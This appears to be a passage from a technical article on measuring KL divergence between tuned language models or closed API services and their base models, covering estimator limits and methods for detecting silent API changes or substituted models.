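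The replies have to be in the context when the networks score later turns, but their tokens must not enter the sum. A language model assigns probabilities to a tool's output, but these have no effect on what the tool returns. If the two networks' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token on a 2,000-token error log, including the log would add or subtract 40 spurious nats.

The cancellation fails if the environments differ. A base model without access to a search engine can't produce a transcript that contains search results, which makes the KL infinite. Both models therefore need the same tools. A second language model called as a tool counts as part of the environment only if the base system would call the same one. If the developer also tuned the second model, its tokens belong in the sum.

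For agents, the full-transcript KL is usually more useful for safety than the final-answer KL. An agent may delete a file or send an email during the transcript without mentioning it in the final answer. The event bound from the first section applies to these actions if the KL covers everything the model wrote, including its tool calls. A small KL over final answers alone does not bound how often the agent deletes files.

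## A closed service that returns only text

An outsider who can send prompts to a service and read its answers, but never sees their probabilities, cannot compute log P(y). This rules out every estimator that averages log-ratios. The remaining options depend mainly on access to the base model. If its weights are public, as when a company tunes an open model and sells access to the result, the outsider can still compute log Q(y) for each answer. Developers of closed services usually keep the base model private too, so the outsider can at best get samples from it.

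With public weights, the starting point is the identity that bounded the KL of search procedures in the previous section:

KL(P||Q) = average surprisal of the service's answers under Q − entropy of P.

If the service hides a reasoning trace, both terms refer to the visible answer alone.

The average surprisal is easy to estimate. Suppose 500-token answers have an average surprisal of 250 nats under the base model, with a standard deviation of 80. A thousand answers to different prompts then give a standard error of 2.5 nats. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives a guarantee that doesn't require estimating the standard deviation. If no text has a surprisal above F, the average over N samples is within F√(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For F = 4,500 nats and 95% confidence, that is ±193 nats with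 a thousand samples and ±6 with a million. The guarantee is much looser than the standard error because it allows for surprisals near F, which real services rarely produce.

### Why samples don't reveal the entropy

The entropy is the average of −log P(y), and a sample of texts that are all different provides very little information about it. Suppose an ideal sampler would give the service's answers to one prompt an entropy of 200 nats, so that the KL is 50. A real service might seed its random number generator with only 32 bits. The prompt then has at most 4.3 billion possible answers, so the entropy can't exceed 22.2 nats and the KL is about 228. An outsider who collects 10,000 answers has roughly a 1% chance of seeing a repeat, and without one can't tell from the sample whether the service uses the ideal sampler or the 32-bit seed.

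The answer most people would give here, 50 nats, depends on treating the seed as a technicality. That is an assumption about how the sampler works, and the samples can't confirm it.

McAllester and Stratos prove that the problem is general. Their result covers any method that takes the number of texts that appeared once, twice and so on, and returns a lower bound on the entropy that is valid for every distribution with confidence 1 − δ. For N ≥ 50 samples and any k ≥ 2, this bound exceeds log(2kN²) with probability at most δ + 1.01/k. With 10,000 samples and k = 100, log(2kN²) is 23.7 nats. Since a lower bound on entropy gives an upper bound on KL, the outsider can't guarantee that the KL in the example is below about 226 nats, even if it is 50.

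### A stand-in model gives a lower bound

Upper bounds on entropy are much easier, and they give lower bounds on KL. Take any language model R whose probabilities the outsider can compute. The service's answers have an average surprisal under R of at least their entropy, so

KL(P||Q) ≥ E [ log R(y) − log Q(y) ], with y drawn from the service.

The shortfall equals KL(P||R). In the yes/no example, P gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.5. A rough imitation R that gives "yes" 0.8 yields an estimate of 0.331 nats, while the true value is 0.368.

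A natural choice for R is the base model, fine-tuned on a few thousand of the service's answers. The drop in loss on new answers is then the lower bound. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.38 nats per token on 500-token answers, the KL is at least 60 nats. Ready-made open models can also serve as R. Kishino and colleagues similarly used the lowest average surprisal among many models to bound the entropy of a fixed text collection, and got 0.71 bits per byte. An outsider choosing among many models should select the best on one set of answers and compute the bound on another, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low.

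A few answers to which R assigns almost no probability could drag the average log-ratio far down. Mixing R equally with Q before scoring keeps every log-ratio at or above −log 2 and lowers the bound by at most 0.69 nats. Capping each log-ratio at 300 nats can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. With 10,000 fresh answers, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the sampling error to 3.7 nats at 95% confidence. An average of 59.3 nats would therefore give a lower bound of 55.6 nats on the KL at that confidence level.

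The outsider in this example can conclude that the KL is between about 56 and 250 nats, where the upper end is the surprisal. A better imitation would raise the lower end. Treating R as a perfect copy turns the lower bound into a point estimate, but the outsider can't tell from the data how good the copy is.

### When the base model is also only sampled

Without log Q(y), certified lower bounds become far weaker. McAllester and Stratos consider a rule B that takes complete knowledge of P, N outputs sampled from Q and a confidence parameter δ, and returns a number. Suppose that for every P, Q and δ, this number is a valid lower bound on KL(P||Q) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for any Q and any N ≥ 2, the number is below log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

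The proof replaces Q with a slightly different base model,

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P,

which behaves exactly like the service once in N outputs. No output is more than N times as likely under P as under Q̃, so KL(P||Q̃) is at most log N. Yet a sample of N outputs from Q̃ has at least a one in four chance of containing none of the special ones, and it then looks exactly like a sample from Q. A rule that is reliable for Q̃ has to stay below log N there, so it must usually stay below log N for Q as well.

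With a million base outputs, the ceiling is 13.8 nats, and each further nat takes 2.7 times as many outputs. The ceiling applies even to someone who knows P completely, which the outsider doesn't. The theorem does not cover a base model with public weights, because anyone can then compute Q(y) for the service's answers and check whether the base model ever behaves that way. This is why the 10,000 answers above could certify 55.6 nats, even though log 10,000 is only 9.2.

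A single event shows what is achievable below the ceiling. Suppose 60% of the service's answers open with a particular kind of greeting, and none of a million base-model outputs do. If the true base rate were above 3 in a million, a million outputs would contain at least one such greeting 95% of the time. Treating the 60% as known and the base rate as at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, the event bound from the first section gives

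KL ≥ 0.6 log(0.6 / 0.000003) + 0.4 log(0.4 / 0.999997) = 7.0 nats.

If the 60% is an estimate from 1,000 answers, using 57% and 3.7 in a million allows for sampling error in both rates and gives a bound of 6.4 nats with 95% confidence overall. The rates can be pooled over prompts as long as both models receive the same prompts in the same proportions. The event must be chosen before the counting starts, because searching a thousand phrases for the most striking difference and then computing the bound on the same samples will pick out differences that are partly luck.

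With these samples, even an event that occurs in every answer would give a certified bound of only 12.7 nats, just under the theorem's ceiling. Public weights for the base model remove this limit too, because the model's probability of opening with a fixed phrase can then be computed exactly. If the greeting is such a phrase and its probability is one in a billion, the bound would rise from 7.0 to 11.8 nats.

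### Classifiers and variational estimators

Most general-purpose methods for estimating KL divergence from samples train a neural network to tell the two sources apart. With equal numbers of texts from the service and the base model, the ideal classifier's log-odds that a text y came from the service equal log P(y) − log Q(y). Averaging these log-odds over new answers from the service estimates the KL divergence without knowing either probability.

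Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that this typically works when the KL is below about 20 nats but often fails badly above that, because classification becomes too easy. Once the classifier gives a service text log-odds of 15, its training loss on that text is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and raising the log-odds to 60 barely reduces the loss. The estimate then hardly depends on the data, and is determined instead by the network's design, how long it is trained and how strongly the training method discourages large outputs.

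The paper shows the same failure with a very narrow normal distribution and a broad one, a problem with one adjustable parameter and no difficulty in training. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was far off, although the true KL is only about 13 nats. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Their remedy is to create a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. This gave accurate results for values above 30 nats. Text has a natural chain if the base model will continue any prefix. An evaluator can cut each answer into ten pieces. For each piece, the base model receives the prompt and the service's text up to that point and writes its own next piece, and the evaluator trains a classifier to distinguish it from the service's. By the chain rule, the ten KLs add up to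 the total. A total of 60 nats then averages 6 per piece, which is low enough for classifiers to work, though a few pieces may account for most of the total. The log N ceiling also applies roughly to each piece instead of to the whole answer, because the base model is continuing prefixes it would almost never have written itself.

Variational estimators skip classification and maximize a formula that can never exceed the KL on average. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by penalized convex risk minimization*, use

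KL(P||Q) ≥ E_P [ log g(y) ] − E_Q [ g(y) ] + 1

for any positive function g. The two sides are equal when g = P/Q. If the family of functions searched doesn't contain that ratio, the maximum falls short, and the result partly describes the family. In their simulations, one of two function families failed to converge on a three-dimensional problem with a KL of 1.44 nats. The other did well, but the convergence proof assumes that P/Q lies between two fixed positive constants, which is hopeless for long texts in any useful range.

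*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that even with a perfect g, equal to P/Q, the variance of the estimate is at least (exp(KL) − 1)/n for n samples from Q. If the KL is 20 nats, the standard deviation with a million samples is at least 22 nats. Whole-text k3 has the same instability with the two models exchanged. A popular alternative, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), avoids this variance by never returning more than log n.

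McAllester and Stratos compared such estimators of mutual information on normally distributed data for which the true value was known, using batches of 128. Mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. The Donsker–Varadhan bound in the table is closely related to Nguyen and colleagues' formula. The last column gives estimates made by fitting a probability model to each distribution and taking the difference.

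| True value, nats | Donsker–Varadhan | Nguyen and colleagues | CPC | Fitted probability models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

On the last row, estimates from the same data range from 5 to 104 nats. These figures make the estimators look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers tuned each one towards the true value, which a real user doesn't know. The fitted models did best partly because both the models and the data were normal. When the researchers applied the method to shuffled pairs of news articles, whose true value is zero, it returned −2.38 bits, so the difference of two fitted terms isn't a bound in either direction. The stand-in method above avoids this problem because the base model's term is exact and only the service's is fitted.

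Song and Ermon suggest checking whether an estimator gives two independent answers together twice the KL of one, as it should. The classifier-style estimators they tested on images failed this check when the true value was high. An outsider can run the same check by joining answers to unrelated prompts.

### What language-model maps measure

A different approach compares models by the log-probabilities they assign to the same texts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does this for 552 models, using thousands of fixed responses to fixed prompts. Half the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities across these responses approximates their KL divergence. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this formula for models that differ only slightly. The method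 takes little compute because each model scores the texts only once, after which any pair can be compared.

Oyama and colleagues checked the approximation against ordinary Monte Carlo estimates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for eight instruction-tuned models with 10,000 prompts, and 0.83 for 24 models with 1,000 prompts. The shared texts in these tests were the models' own answers, which were also used for the Monte Carlo estimates. This overlap probably improved the agreement.

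A high rank correlation means that the method usually puts pairs of models in the right order, but it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large. In the yes/no example, KL(P||Q) is 0.368 nats, while half the variance is 0.217 nats with texts drawn from P and 0.603 with texts drawn from Q. The error is larger for an exact filter that keeps 5% of outputs. If all the fixed texts pass the filter, the log-ratio is constant, so the estimate is zero instead of 3.0 nats.

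The estimate is also the same in both directions, so Oyama and colleagues averaged the two Monte Carlo KLs before comparing. With the directions kept separate, the correlation across the 24 models fell to 0.71, and to 0.62 for models from different families. They also sampled the answers with top-p 0.95 and top-k 50 but scored them with the networks' ordinary probabilities, so the benchmark understates the KL for the truncated systems that generated them. None of the tested models was a pretrained base, and a base model and its chat version may be too far apart for a formula that assumes small differences.

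The maps don't help with a closed service because they require the probability of a text that somebody else chose, and a service that returns only its own answers doesn't provide that. The paper leaves closed models to future work.

### Detecting a difference is easier than measuring it

Testing whether two services differ takes few samples. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers by counting how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If matches are more common within each set than between the sets, the distributions differ. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and compression to lower precision, at a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models as different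 from the published weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin use the test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, to rank how far endpoints are from Meta's weights. Some were further away than an entirely different model would have been. But KL has no upper limit, whereas the statistic is at most 2 if the similarity score is scaled so that every text scores 1 against itself. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL to total variation distance, implies that the KL is at least half the statistic, so the test can never show that the KL is more than 1 nat. A tiny p-value doesn't show that the KL is large either, since enough samples will produce one even for a KL of 0.01 nats.

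Newer monitoring methods are better at detecting a change but no better at measuring its size. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the service switches between the two tokens, and a minute change to the weights makes it return only one. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only tests.

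Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, and an update raises one token's logit by 0.001. At temperature 1, the KL between the new and old next-token distributions is about 10⁻⁷ nats. At temperature zero, the service goes from an even split to always choosing one token, a KL of 0.69 nats. The method works by magnifying small changes, so its output can't measure their size.

Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They couldn't search two others because the service hid the reasoning trace, including the first token. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found persistent changes on eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

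Some services also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, do this. If the log-probabilities cover every token the service writes, and the base model's weights are public, the outsider can check whether the values already reflect the sampling settings and then return to plain Monte Carlo. Chauvin and colleagues used the log-probabilities to detect changes in the endpoints. Over four months of hourly checks, they found 36 suspected changes at six providers, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year.

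Changes this frequent affect any KL measurement that takes weeks. If the service changes halfway through, the samples come from a mixture of two systems, and the KL of a mixture is at most the average of the two systems' KLs. A lower bound for the mixture therefore holds for that average, but it may not hold for the version now in use. Running an inexpensive change test alongside the sampling would show when to start again. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one users reach, so documentation may not reveal a change.

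Sampling through a reseller adds the risk that the model isn't the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A pass also doesn't put a useful upper limit on the KL. If an update made a service reveal a memorized password in one answer out of 10,000, a test with 250 answers would miss it more than 97% of the time.
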